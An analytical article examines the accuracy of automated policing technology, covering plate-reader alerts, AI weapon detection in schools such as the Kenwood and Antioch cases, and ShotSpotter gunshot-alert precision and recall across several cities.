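On August 6, 2026, a camera in Brookfield, Wisconsin, correctly read the plate of a car with an outdated alert, so officers could not have caught the error by looking at the plate. Milwaukee police had listed the car in connection with a homicide, seized it, searched it for evidence and returned it to its owner, who had lent it to someone else at the time of the killing. But they had not removed the alert. Brookfield officers stopped the owner on the highway with guns drawn and phoned Milwaukee only afterward,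 according to FOX6 News' *Flock system mix-up, Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person*. Milwaukee police then said they no longer wanted the car.

There had been other warnings. The owner said at the scene that police had just released the car from evidence, TMJ4 reported, and the car had an evidence-lot sticker. According to the dispatch record, the homicide entry described a Buick Enclave, but the plate belonged to a Chevrolet Traverse. Brookfield's police chief said the officers had acted consistently with the information they had. A Milwaukee police inspector, quoted in FOX6 News' *Milwaukee police defend Flock cameras amid misuse investigations*, blamed human error, not the technology. The camera was not at fault, but the network passed Milwaukee's mistake to officers in another town, who treated the entry as current. A call beforehand, as Roseville's procedure requires, would probably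 have prevented the stop.

Even a call to the listing agency may not reveal an error if the agency has the wrong plate in its own records. Brian Hofer, whom police held at gunpoint in 2018 because of an outdated entry for a rental car, told CBS News that manual checks are necessary but insufficient for this reason. In Colorado, a county clerk confused a driver's plate with a similar one when entering a warrant, according to Gadget Review's *Database Error Leaves Colorado Driver Facing Repeated Police Stops*. The camera read his plate correctly, the plate matched the entry, and the warrant was active. To find the error, somebody would have had to compare the entry with the original court file or the driver's name with the one on the warrant. Police in Cherry Hills Village, where the driver lives, suppressed their own alerts for his car after two stops, but they could not remove the plate from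 the state's list.

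## Weapon detection in camera footage, and the people who check it

A gun in a school is harder to detect than a license plate, which is flat, standardized and always on display. The gun is small, usually half covered by a hand, and may be in view for only a few seconds before someone fires it. In published tests, detectors trained on clear pictures lost most of their accuracy on real crime footage. Vendors therefore rely on people to check alerts and remove false alarms, which works only if nobody acts on an alert before the check is finished.

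### From regions of a frame to one alert

An object detector picks out rectangular regions of each video frame and scores each one on how closely it resembles a gun. When several overlapping regions cover the same object, the software keeps only the one with the highest score. A region that scores above a set threshold counts as a detection.

*Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (Olmos, Tabik and Herrera, 2017) compared two ways of choosing which regions of a picture to check. The first moved a small window across the picture in 60-pixel steps and classified the contents at each step. It took 1.5 seconds per picture and found only about a third of the pistols. The second, a network called Faster R-CNN, proposes regions likely to contain an object and scores only those. It took 0.19 seconds per picture and found all 304 pistols in the test pictures. Newer detectors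 find and score objects in a single pass. One of these, YOLOv8, is the basis of the weapon detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026).

Faster R-CNN also flagged 57 of 304 harmless pictures, a false alarm rate of 19%. At five frames a second, that would mean about one false alarm every second, so the researchers required detections in five successive frames before sounding an alarm. This rule would cut the rate to about one in 4,000 (0.19 to the fifth power) only if errors in different frames were independent, and frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical. The rule removes momentary errors, such as those caused by a flash of glare, but does little about a shiny object that someone holds still in a gun-like position. It also lowers recall when a real gun is visible in only a few frames.

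Qi, Tan and colleagues (2021) added more steps in *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video*. Their camera first checks for motion, then looks for a gun, tracks the object from frame to frame and classifies it repeatedly. If it classifies the object as a gun more than three times, it sends a cropped picture to a server, where a larger network checks it again. In a test on 998 pictures of guns and 980 other pictures, that network had a recall of 99.7% and a precision of 96%. These figures imply that it mistook about 42 of the other pictures, or 4%, for guns. The researchers called false alarms an open problem.

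### Why guns are hard to detect on security cameras

A gun covers fewer pixels the farther it is from the camera. For an object seen side-on near the middle of the picture,

pixels across = object length × picture width / (2 × distance × tan(half the viewing angle))

In the picture from a hypothetical camera with a 90-degree view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, a pistol 20 centimeters long would span 48 pixels at 4 meters, 16 at 12 meters and fewer than 10 at 20 meters. It would span fewer still if pointed toward the camera. Software may then shrink the picture to save computing time. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) describes resizing every image to 640 by 640 pixels, which would reduce the pistol at 12 meters from 16 pixels to about five.

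Poor light makes detection even harder because the camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs a moving gun. In a thirtieth of a second, a hand moving at 2 meters per second travels almost 7 centimeters, a third of the pistol's length.

Researchers often train detectors on much easier pictures. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) notes that most public handgun datasets show the weapon in profile, filling the picture, against a plain background. When Olmos and colleagues examined the false alarms of an early version of their detector, they found that it mostly treated white backgrounds as part of the pistol, because most of the training pictures had white backgrounds. Qi and colleagues took many of their 51,000 gun pictures from a database of firearms in films.

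Realistic data is still scarce. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists a lack of labeled video among the main obstacles, along with small guns, poor picture quality and look-alike objects. The 2026 multi-task framework's developers trained their own weapon detector because they found no public model robust enough for surveillance. They combined two public collections into 14,336 images, including pictures of harmless hand-held objects so the network would learn not to flag them. The 2026 threat-detection project's researchers found few Indian public scenes in existing datasets, so they filmed 15 local scenes of blunt weapons, but with a smartphone rather than installed security cameras.

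### Tests on surveillance footage

Olmos and colleagues tested their detector on seven low-quality YouTube videos, six of them film clips. Recall fell from 100% on the test pictures to between 11% and 60%. Across all seven videos, the detector found 889 of 1,923 visible pistols, or 46%, counting each frame separately. It still raised the alarm in 27 of 30 selected scenes, because an alarm requires detections in only five consecutive frames. But the researchers selected scenes in which a person could clearly see the pistol. The videos also total only about two minutes at normal speed, too little to estimate how many false alarms a camera would raise in a day.

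Yellapragada, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a more demanding test in *CCTV-Gun*, using five detectors and three sets of footage. Actors staged the scenes in two of the sets, MGD and USRT. The third, UCF, contains security footage of 74 real robberies and shootings. The researchers first trained and tested the detectors on different images from the same set, then trained them on two sets and tested them on the third. The scores below are average precision, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

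| Test footage | Average handgun size | Trained on the same set | Trained on the other two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGD (staged) | 25 pixels | 89 | 53 |
| USRT (staged) | 47 pixels | 44 | 23 |
| UCF (real crimes) | 16 pixels | 52 | 8 |

*Handgun scores, averaged over the five detectors.*

The fall from 52 to 8 on real crimes is the most relevant result for a school or city. The average score for finding people in the same footage also fell, from 88 to 34, so the detectors apparently struggled with the dim, coarse pictures in general, not just with guns. When the researchers trained the five detectors on both staged sets before the real one, four did worse than with the real set alone, and the fifth did no better.

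USRT's pictures show the largest guns but produced the lowest scores in the same-set test, so size alone doesn't explain the scores. USRT probably scored low because two-thirds of its pictures contain no handgun and many show knives, flashlights or long guns, which the detector was supposed to ignore. Guns partly covered by a hand or something else were also harder to detect, and the detectors scored between 21 and 44 on 34 UCF pictures of them.

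The scoring method exaggerates the problem somewhat. A detection counted only if the software's box and the researchers' box shared at least half of the total area they covered. A 16-pixel box fails if it is three pixels too far right and three too low, although a guard would still look at the right person. But the same rule applied to the score of 52, so it can't account for most of the fall. The 52 may be too high if frames from the same robbery ended up in both the training and test pictures.

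These detectors are several years old. Plate readers improved greatly between 2022 and 2026 with more varied training data, and weapon detectors may have too, particularly commercial ones with larger private datasets. A buyer can't predict a current product's performance from the 2023 scores. But the scores do show that success on staged footage, the kind a vendor can easily demonstrate, is weak evidence of success on footage of real crimes.

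### False alarms across 7,000 cameras

Suppose each camera raises one false alarm a month. The 7,000 cameras in Baltimore County's schools would then raise about 233 a day (7,000 / 30). At 20 seconds each, a reviewer could check them all in about 80 minutes. Armed police could not respond to every one, so the system depends on reviewers to screen out the false alarms.

The county's records suggest that the invented rate is plausible. Maryland's inspector general for education found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it passed on required a call to police (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The Baltimore Banner reported that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, and those alerts were the 4% that passed the filter, the software flagged at least 50,000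 objects in about two years, or roughly 70 a day.

Together, the two percentages mean fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects led to a police notification. According to a lawsuit over the Kenwood incident, more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. That claim goes further than the inspector general's finding, because some alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. Flagging a realistic toy gun is an understandable mistake, and staff still need to know about the toy. The district's figures don't include recall.

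### Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools gives this timeline, which the Banner also published:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a county police representative review the alert and cancel it |
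| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Omnilert attributed the false alarm to the lighting, the coloring of the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025). The inspector general focused more on Allen's hand, which was near hip or pocket level with something sticking out slightly beyond the fingers. The two accounts are compatible, since a reflective object at a person's hip can resemble a pistol in a coarse image. But Allen, who said police showed him the image, thought it looked like a bag of chips. The Banner reported that Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy. Outsiders therefore can't judge how easy the mistake was to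 spot.

According to the lawsuit, the software gave the object a 90% probability of being a firearm. If that were a true probability, nine in ten alerts with this score would show a firearm. In the district, fewer than one in 100 forwarded alerts required police, which is hard to reconcile with that rate unless scores this high are very rare. The score is better understood as a measure of how closely the object resembled the training pictures.

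Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the image before the alert went to the school and saw "what appeared to be a firearm," a company spokesperson told The Banner. Within two minutes, the three officials who canceled the alert correctly concluded that there was no firearm.

The cancellation did not help anyone who acted on an earlier copy of the alert. Fifteen people had received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. The inspector general found that users who enlarged the image on a phone could miss the cancellation message. The lawsuit alleges that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot, which would not show a later cancellation. The call that patrol officers received was for a person with a weapon, although the image was doubtful.

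According to the complaint, as reported in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars arrived, and eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran toward the boys. The officers handcuffed and searched all four. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert," which suggests that at least some of the police knew or guessed that the report had come from software.

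The inspector general found no evidence that the software was biased, noting that it analyzes objects and doesn't use race as an input. Allen's grandfather still suspects bias, since all four boys are Black. Such a system can still make more mistakes with one group than another, for instance if the contrast between hand and object affects its score. Settling the question would require comparing false alarm rates between groups.

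### When a human check removes errors

Human review helps most when it adds information. An Omnilert alert includes a short video as well as a still picture, so a reviewer may see that the person is eating from a snack bag. Calling someone at the scene would add more, just as a Roseville officer who reads the physical plate learns something the camera could not supply. A reviewer who has only the picture that misled the software is likely to repeat some of its mistakes.

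A second reviewer can therefore help less than the first reviewer's results suggest. In the example with 233 false alarms a day, a first reviewer who removes 96% leaves about nine. If a second reviewer independently removes 96% of those, about one false alarm gets through every three days. But the nine that remain are the most gun-like of the 233, and if they fool the second reviewer half the time, nearly five a day get through. Each check also loses some real guns. If the detector has a recall of 80% and two reviewers each pass 95% of the real guns they see, the whole process catches 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 72%, of real guns.

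Reviewers can also trust the software too much, accepting its answer even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the organizations representing the four boys, recommends training staff to recognize this bias but cites no experiments on weapon alerts. The Kenwood incident is weak evidence of automation bias because Omnilert's reviewer may have deferred to the software, independently mistaken the bag for a gun, or followed a policy of passing on anything doubtful. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving two groups of reviewers the same images and showing only one group the software's box and score.

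The rarity of guns pushes reviewers in the other direction, toward canceling alerts. A reviewer who canceled every alert would almost always be right, like the unplugged gunshot detector described earlier. Months of false alerts for umbrellas and phones could make anyone quick to cancel.

Time pressure makes both errors more likely. Musa reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told CNN the software detects a visible gun in less than a second and in most cases starts an emergency response within 20 seconds. The reviewer has to decide within that time, which is less than half of what ShotSpotter's reviewers have for a recording. More time would improve the check, but the delay could lead to more deaths if an armed attacker is in the building.

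Human review only helps if people can't bypass it. In Baltimore County, principals received alerts at the same time as the reviewers, officially just for awareness. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also found that the district loses control of the notifications once police become involved. The district responded by retraining staff and reminding principals to contact its safety office. Training may help, but the inspector general couldn't verify that staff had received the original in-person training, because nobody produced attendance records.

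Withholding alerts from principals until a reviewer has validated them would be a more reliable fix. At Kenwood, this would have delayed the principal's alert by two minutes at most and prevented the armed response. In a real attack, that delay could keep a principal from locking the doors. The Lawyers' Committee's proposal would avoid the delay by recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers. At Kenwood, dispatchers would have had 11 minutes to receive the cancellation before the principal's report.

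### Antioch High School

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old student and then himself. Omnilert was running at the school but raised no alert before the shooting. The next day, the district's spokesperson said the shooter had been too far away for the cameras to detect the pistol, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025).

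The company gives a different explanation in a statement published with WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*. It says the district had installed the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including only one in the cafeteria, which pointed at another part of the room. It also says that, as far as it knows, the shooter kept the gun hidden until the attack.

The difference matters to other buyers because a better detector or a closer camera might have caught a gun that was in the picture but too small, while no detector could have found one that was never in the picture. The footage should show which happened. Omnilert points out that the cafeteria camera later triggered an alert for police officers with drawn guns. This is good evidence that the software was working, but officers searching a room hold their guns in the open for much longer than an attacker who draws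 and fires at once.

Coverage can matter more than the detector's accuracy. Suppose a detector recognizes 90% of the guns that its cameras capture, but runs on only a quarter of the cameras. If an attacker draws a gun in view of one randomly chosen camera, the chance of an alert is 0.25 × 0.90, or about 23%. If the attacker walks past ten cameras with the gun out, the chance of passing at least one running the detector is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

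This helps explain why people disagree about the technology's value. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told CNN that a gun usually becomes visible only shortly before someone uses it, which leaves almost no time to intervene. The Nashville district argues that the software would have triggered an alert at the Covenant School, where an armed intruder killed six people in 2023. Both can be right because they are describing different kinds of attack. In an attack like the one at Antioch, even an immediate alert would probably come too late to prevent the first shots, though it might bring help sooner.

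### Whether the system "worked as intended"

After Kenwood, the superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do," and Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed, according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. After Antioch, Omnilert said its system "did not malfunction in any way."

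The first claim is fair for the software that analyzes the pictures, but not for everything the district bought. A detector with a low threshold is supposed to send doubtful objects to people, and the district's reviewers quickly canceled this alert. But Omnilert also sells a monitoring service, for which the district budgeted $560,000 a year, and that service's staff passed the image on. The product also included the notifications that made a cancellation easy to overlook.

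The Antioch claim is plausible if the camera pointed elsewhere. But a student wounded in the shooting is suing Omnilert, and the complaint quotes marketing in which the company promised to detect firearms "before a shot is fired," according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. The complaint also alleges that Omnilert later removed words such as "reliably" from its website and added a warning about false alerts. No court has ruled on these allegations.

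Hardly any outcome could show that the system had failed if false alarms count as normal operation because people are supposed to check them, and missed guns do too because the camera couldn't capture them. The claim that a system "worked as intended" can be tested only if the vendor states beforehand how many false alarms to expect per camera and what share of visible guns the system will detect at a given distance and in a given light.

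## What police records can show about accuracy

Several cities have compared gunshot alerts with what officers found when they arrived. These comparisons seldom establish how accurate the detector is, because a real shot may leave no evidence and a shot the detector misses may go unreported. But they do narrow the possible range of precision and recall, and in some cities that range is hard to reconcile with the vendor's figures.

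### What unconfirmed alerts leave open

For June 2023, precision in New York was somewhere between 13% and 95%, because police could neither confirm nor rule out 771 of 940 ShotSpotter alerts. To narrow that range, the city would have to know how often officers find evidence when there really was a shot. If q is that share, and every confirmed alert was real gunfire, then

precision = share of alerts confirmed / q

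| Share of real shots for which officers find evidence (q) | Precision in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| 75% | 17% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 25% | 52% |
| 13.7% | 95% |

For precision to reach 95%, officers would have to find nothing at about six out of seven real shootings. This is possible. The New York City Comptroller found that officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert, which may not be enough time to find one casing on a dark street. The audit contains no estimate of q, and the police can't calculate one from their alerts without knowing which were real.

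The true minimum could also be somewhat below 13%, because some confirmed alerts may not have been gunfire. New York police count an alert as confirmed if they find a gun, ballistic evidence, video, a victim or an eyewitness, if they make an arrest, or if a 911 caller reports a shooting. Callers, like the software, can mistake fireworks for gunfire. Of the 122 confirmed alerts, 89 had a matching 911 call, and the audit doesn't show how many of those had any other evidence. In the very unlikely case that none did and every caller was wrong, only 33 alerts, or 3.5%, would remain.

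The police department objects to using confirmed shootings as a measure. It points out that its tracking report records only what officers found on their first visit, so an alert stays unconfirmed even if evidence turns up later. This is a fair criticism of the 13% figure, but the department could fix this by recording later confirmations, as the Comptroller recommended. The department also said it was open to a better standard and that the auditors had not proposed one.

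The NYPD also argues that the system is useful because alerts bring officers to victims faster and give a more exact location than a 911 call. It adds that officers deter crime simply by investigating, according to Fox 5 New York's *Most alerts from the NYPD's gunfire detection system are unconfirmed shootings*. The Comptroller found that officers reached the scene of an alert 1 minute and 38 seconds sooner than the scene of a 911 call about outdoor shots, while public data had suggested a difference of five minutes. The department replied that callers may wait several minutes before dialing, which is plausible, but neither side can measure that delay. A fast response helps a victim only if there was a shooting, so response times can't replace precision as a measure of the system.

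Some critics use an even less suitable measure of accuracy, the share of alerts that lead police to a gun or a suspect. Gizmodo's *The NYPD's Fancy Gunshot Detector Is Almost Completely Useless* reports a public defense organization's finding that under 1% of more than 75,000 New York alerts led police to either. A perfect detector could also score badly on this measure if most shooters leave before officers arrive.

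### How false alarms raise the contract score

New York's contract score avoids the problem of unconfirmed alerts by counting them all as correct:

published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + wrongly dismissed shootings)

Manhattan's lowest score in 2022 was in February, when the company published 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five. The score was 105 / 135, or 78%, below the 90% target. If the company had also sent the police 100 alerts about fireworks, the score would have risen to 205 / 235, or 87%. With 165 such alerts, the score would have met the target.

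Two later months show how much the number of alerts matters:

| Manhattan, 2022 | Alerts | Missed shootings | Wrongly dismissed shootings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 105 | 25 | 5 | 78% |
| July | 95 | 7 | 11 | 84% |
| August | 153 | 12 | 5 | 90% |

ShotSpotter made 18 known errors in July and 17 in August. It failed in July and passed in August because it sent 58 more alerts. The better score was deserved if those alerts were gunfire, but the formula would have produced the same score if they were not.

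It also counts every alert in the company's favor, even if officers find nothing, but counts a missed shooting against it only if police have confirmed the shooting. Counting only confirmed shootings for both alerts and misses would give a very different result. The Comptroller doesn't report how many of Manhattan's 105 alerts in February 2022 were confirmed as shootings, but 8% to 20% of alerts citywide were confirmed in the months it sampled. At those rates, 8 to 21 of the Manhattan alerts would have been confirmed, and ShotSpotter would have caught 22% to 41% of the confirmed shootings. This range may be too low, because police usually hear of a miss from a caller or a patrol officer, who can help confirm it, while many alerts have no witness.

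If a borough's score falls below the target in at least two months of a quarter, the company owes the city a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. The New York City Comptroller (2024) concluded that the target gives the company "a strong incentive to over-report loud noises." The audit doesn't show that the company acted on this incentive. In the first half of 2023, after the company said it had moved and replaced sensors in Harlem, all five boroughs scored above 90%. Either better sensors or more false alarms could explain the improvement. To find out which, the city would have to look at the number of misses instead of the score.

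### Two sources of reports in Durham

A second source of reports makes it possible to study misses more directly. Durham, North Carolina, tried ShotSpotter in a three-square-mile area for a year from December 15, 2022. Two economists, Cook and Soliman (2024), in *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, sorted every report of gunfire in the area by its source and by what police found:

| Source of report | Confirmed, with a victim | Confirmed, no victim | Unconfirmed | Total |
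|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert and 911 call | 24 | 72 | 118 | 214 |
| Alert only | 2 | 71 | 752 | 825 |
| 911 call only | 26 | 87 | 295 | 408 |
| Total | 52 | 230 | 1,165 | 1,447 |

Durham police confirmed 169 of 1,039 alerts, or 16%. Among alerts without a 911 call, the share was 9%. The figures have no separate category for unfounded alerts, so they don't lower the upper limit on precision, and Cook and Soliman say they cannot estimate how many alerts were false. Police did confirm 73 shootings that nobody had reported to 911, which is a real benefit of the alerts. These made up 26% of all confirmed shootings and led to seven arrests, six of them related to the gunfire.

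The same table gives three estimates of recall:

| Shootings counted | Number with an alert | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All confirmed shootings | 169 of 282 | 60% |
| Confirmed shootings with a victim | 26 of 52 | 50% |
| Confirmed shootings reported to 911 | 96 of 209 | 46% |

The 60% figure is probably too high for confirmable shootings as a whole. The count includes a shooting only if the detector or a caller noticed it, so the denominator leaves out shootings that both missed. It also includes every shooting that only the detector caught, which raises the figure further.

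The figure for shootings with victims largely avoids this problem, because somebody nearly always reports a wounded person. Callers reported 50 of the 52 shootings. But some of the 26 misses were shots fired indoors or in vehicles, which the detector isn't designed to catch. Cook and Soliman attribute eight of the misses to the system itself. The sensors sent no signal in four cases, a reviewer wrongly dismissed the shot in three, and the alert gave the wrong location in one. If the other 18 were all shots that the system isn't meant to detect, it caught 26 of the 34 shootings it should have caught, or 76%. Even this best case is below the 90% that New York's contract requires. With only 52 shootings, chance alone could easily move the 50% detection rate by more than ten points in either direction.

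The 46% figure comes from treating 911 calls as a sample of all shootings. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked. The detector alerted police to 46% of the confirmed shootings that callers reported, so it may also have caught 46% of those that nobody reported. If so, its 169 confirmed shootings would be 46% of a total of about 368 (169 × 209 / 96), and both the detector and the callers would have missed about 86 shootings.

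This reasoning assumes that 911 calls and alerts are independent, so that a shooting reported to 911 is as likely as any other to trigger an alert. That assumption can easily fail because loudness affects both. Suppose a neighborhood has 200 loud shootings, each with a 90% chance of an alert and a 90% chance of a call, and 200 quiet ones, with a 20% chance of each. The detector detects 180 + 40 = 220 of the 400, a recall of 55%. Callers also report 220, but 162 + 8 = 170 of these have an alert, so the estimate from 911 calls is 170 / 220, or 77%. This is too high because callers and microphones both tend to miss the quiet shots.

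Other patterns make the estimate too low. When somebody is shot in an apartment, a relative may call 911 although no outdoor sensor could pick up the sound. Late at night, quieter streets help the microphones, but more people are asleep and may not call. The sensors may also change how often residents call. If residents stopped reporting shots they expected the sensors to catch, too many of the remaining calls would be about shots the sensors missed. In Durham, 911 calls about gunshots fell by 11.8% in the pilot area and by 2.1% in the rest of the city, but Cook and Soliman see no clear sign that residents were relying on the sensors.

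Police confirmation can also create a link between alerts and 911 calls. An alert gives officers a precise location, which could help them find casings and confirm a shooting reported to 911. That would raise the 46%. The effect in Durham was probably small, because Cook and Soliman did not find that alerts helped officers collect evidence when there was also a 911 call. It could be larger in New York, where a 911 call can itself confirm an alert. An estimate based on New York's confirmed shootings would therefore overstate the overlap between alerts and calls.

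None of these effects is large enough to make 90% recall likely in Durham, at least when counting all confirmed shootings. Callers reported 209 confirmed shootings, and the system sent no alert for 113 of them. Its recall for the shots it was meant to detect could have been 90% only if about 102 of those 113 were outside its contract, for instance because they happened indoors.

### How much gunfire goes unreported

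SoundThinking defends its unconfirmed alerts partly by arguing that much gunfire goes unreported. Its *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites Brookings Institution research, which used ShotSpotter data, to estimate that about 12% of gunfire leads to a 911 call. But the share of alerts with a 911 call measures how often people report gunfire only if the alerts were gunfire, so it can't be used as evidence that they were.

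In Durham, only 21% of all alerts had a 911 call. If every alert were real gunfire, this would suggest that residents failed to report 79% of it. Among alerts that police confirmed, 57% had a call. The true reporting rate is probably between these two figures, because a shooting with witnesses is easier to confirm and more likely to prompt a call. Unreported gunfire is certainly common, but a figure based on all alerts overstates it if many of them are false.

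### Three definitions of "confirmed" in Fayetteville

The definition of "confirmed" can change the result more than tenfold. In Fayetteville, North Carolina, Gettleman and Kendall (2025), in *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, studied the first 18 months of the system, up to March 2025. Their records didn't show directly whether officers had confirmed a shot, so they tried three substitutes:

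| What counts as confirmation | Alert only | Alert and 911 call | 911 call only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report matches an entry in the city's data on crimes against persons | 1.5% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| The report has a police incident number | 17.8% | 49.1% | 18.0% |
| Officers recorded evidence, a victim, a witness, an arrest or a report | 23.7% | 67.2% | no data |

The 1.5% figure understates gunfire, since many shots hit nobody and may never appear among crimes against persons, but an incident number doesn't prove that anyone fired a gun. Depending on which row they quote, someone could argue that alerts are as good as 911 calls or only a quarter as good. Gettleman and Kendall conclude that they cannot assess accuracy, mainly because the police didn't supply the outcomes of 911 calls.

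The data allow a rough estimate of precision, the share of alerts that were real gunfire, under strong assumptions. Officers found casings after 52.5% of alerts with a 911 call and 16.5% of alerts without one. If every alert with a call was real gunfire, officers find casings at about half of real shootings. If that rate was the same where nobody called, about 31% of the alerts without a call were real (16.5 / 52.5), and overall precision was about 46%. The same calculation for Durham, using all confirmed shootings instead of casings, gives 36%.

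These estimates could be too low or too high. Shootings that prompt calls probably involve more shots and leave more casings than unreported shootings. Officers would then find evidence less often at unreported shootings, and precision would be higher than estimated. But in some cases fireworks may have prompted both a call about gunfire and an alert, which would make precision lower than estimated. The estimates are still more informative than a range from 16% to 100%, and a city could improve them by comparing only alerts with the same number of rounds.

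Gettleman and Kendall also compared the number of reports each month with the number of recorded gun crimes. The number of 911 calls had a correlation of 0.55 with recorded incidents. When they added ShotSpotter alerts to the calls, the correlation fell to 0.26 and was no longer statistically significant. They treat this as useful evidence that the extra alerts don't correspond to more gun crime. But it is weak evidence of false alarms, because the alerts began halfway through the period, when recorded incidents were falling, and came from about 3% of the city's area. Adding alerts at that point would have weakened the correlation even if every alert had been correct.

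### 911 callers as a comparison

Officers may often fail to find evidence of real shots whether they are responding to an alert or a 911 call, so comparing the two sources should be fairer than judging alerts alone. The results differ from city to city. In Durham, police confirmed 34% of 911 reports and 16% of alerts. A Kansas City study, summarized by the US Justice Department's National Institute of Justice, found that alerts were 15% more likely than 911 calls to be unfounded.

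Pittsburgh's records show almost no difference between ShotSpotter alerts and 911 gunfire calls. Heisler, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System*, a report from the city controller's office, found that police classified 25% of alerts and 24% of calls as unfounded, and wrote reports for 16% of alerts and 14% of calls. The controller's office also rated 63% of alerts "productive", but in most of these, officers recorded that no report was needed. Without those cases, the productive share is about 17%.

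911 calls reporting gunfire also have low confirmation rates, and callers may be wrong nearly as often as ShotSpotter. But the comparison favors callers, because a caller can be a witness and help police confirm the shooting. The 911 calls in Pittsburgh also come from the whole city, while the sensors cover just over a third of it.

### Where the 97% and 0.5% come from

SoundThinking's own figures are far better than any of these. Its *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system* cites a false positive rate of "just 0.5%" across all customers but doesn't describe a test. The figure comes from Edgeworth's audits, which count only customer complaints that the company accepted.

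Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) extended the earlier audit by a year. ShotSpotter published 270,367 alerts in 2022. Edgeworth calculated an accuracy of 97.63% and a false positive rate of 0.36%, or about 970 false alarms in a year across all customers.

New York's records show how many false alarms such a count can leave out. At a rate of 0.36%, about three of the 940 alerts in June 2023 would have been false. Officers found a harmless cause for 47, or 5%, and that figure excludes unconfirmed alerts. Fireworks before the Fourth of July may make June worse than most months, but they can hardly explain a fourteenfold difference unless New York is very unusual. More likely, the police didn't report most of the 47 to the company, or its reviewers disagreed with the officers. Pittsburgh's 25% is even further from 0.36%, although officers there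 may have used "unfounded" for some alerts where they found nothing.

Edgeworth also ran a test that kept the customers who rarely report errors instead of leaving them out. It raised the reporting rates of the lowest 10% to that of the customer at the tenth percentile and assumed that every additional report was a real error. Accuracy again fell by less than one percentage point. But the customer at the tenth percentile still reports fewer errors than about 90% of the others, so this test can't reveal widespread under-reporting either.

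The 97% figure also obscures missed gunfire, even when customers report it. Type Investigations (2024) worked with the newspaper South Side Weekly to compare alerts with police records in Chicago, whose contract required ShotSpotter to detect at least 90% of eligible outdoor gunfire. The reporters excluded shootings indoors and in vehicles. They counted any alert within half a mile and an hour of an incident as a detection, which probably credited the system with some unrelated alerts. By this measure, ShotSpotter detected about 78% of all recorded gun crimes and 70% of shootings with victims between January 2023 and August 2024. In the police department's spreadsheet, 41% of shootings with victims had no alert, though the spreadsheet may include indoor shootings.

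ShotSpotter sent Chicago police more than 70,000 alerts in those 20 months, or about 42,000 a year. The reporters counted nearly 500 shootings with victims that it missed in 2023. Police emailed the company at least 575 times that year about missed or mislocated shots. If each email reported one error, errors would equal 1.4% of the year's alerts, and an accuracy score based on complaints would be nearly 99%, even though the detector missed three in ten shootings with victims. The police may have been diligent in reporting those misses, but the score stays high because it compares them with tens of thousands of alerts that nobody disputed.

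The company rejects this analysis. Its lawyer told the reporters that their data were selective and did not reflect the contract's criteria, and that Chicago police had never found a breach although the city stood to gain financially from one. Excluding silenced and small-caliber shots probably wouldn't close the 20-point gap. The public data don't identify silencers, and some shots may have been of too small a caliber, but the reporters note that criminals rarely use silencers and that police rarely trace guns below .25 caliber to crimes. We can't conclude much from the absence of a declared breach without knowing how Chicago calculated compliance, and SoundThinking's statement refers to police feedback and monthly scorecards.

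SoundThinking has also argued that alerts are "digital" evidence of gun crimes. A recording can be evidence if an independent expert examines it. But if the alert alone counts as confirmation, every false alarm is counted as a correct detection.

### Evaluations from 2026

Recent evaluations have mostly examined crime and response times instead of accuracy. Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024, and in May 2026 the University of Chicago Justice Project concluded that crime and police response times had not increased afterward (McDevitt, 2026, *Mayor says UChicago ShotSpotter study affirms contract cancellation was right call*). SoundThinking responded that a descriptive before-and-after comparison is "not a rigorous causal evaluation." That objection is reasonable, because crime can change for many other reasons, but it applies equally to police departments that credit their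 detectors when crime falls.

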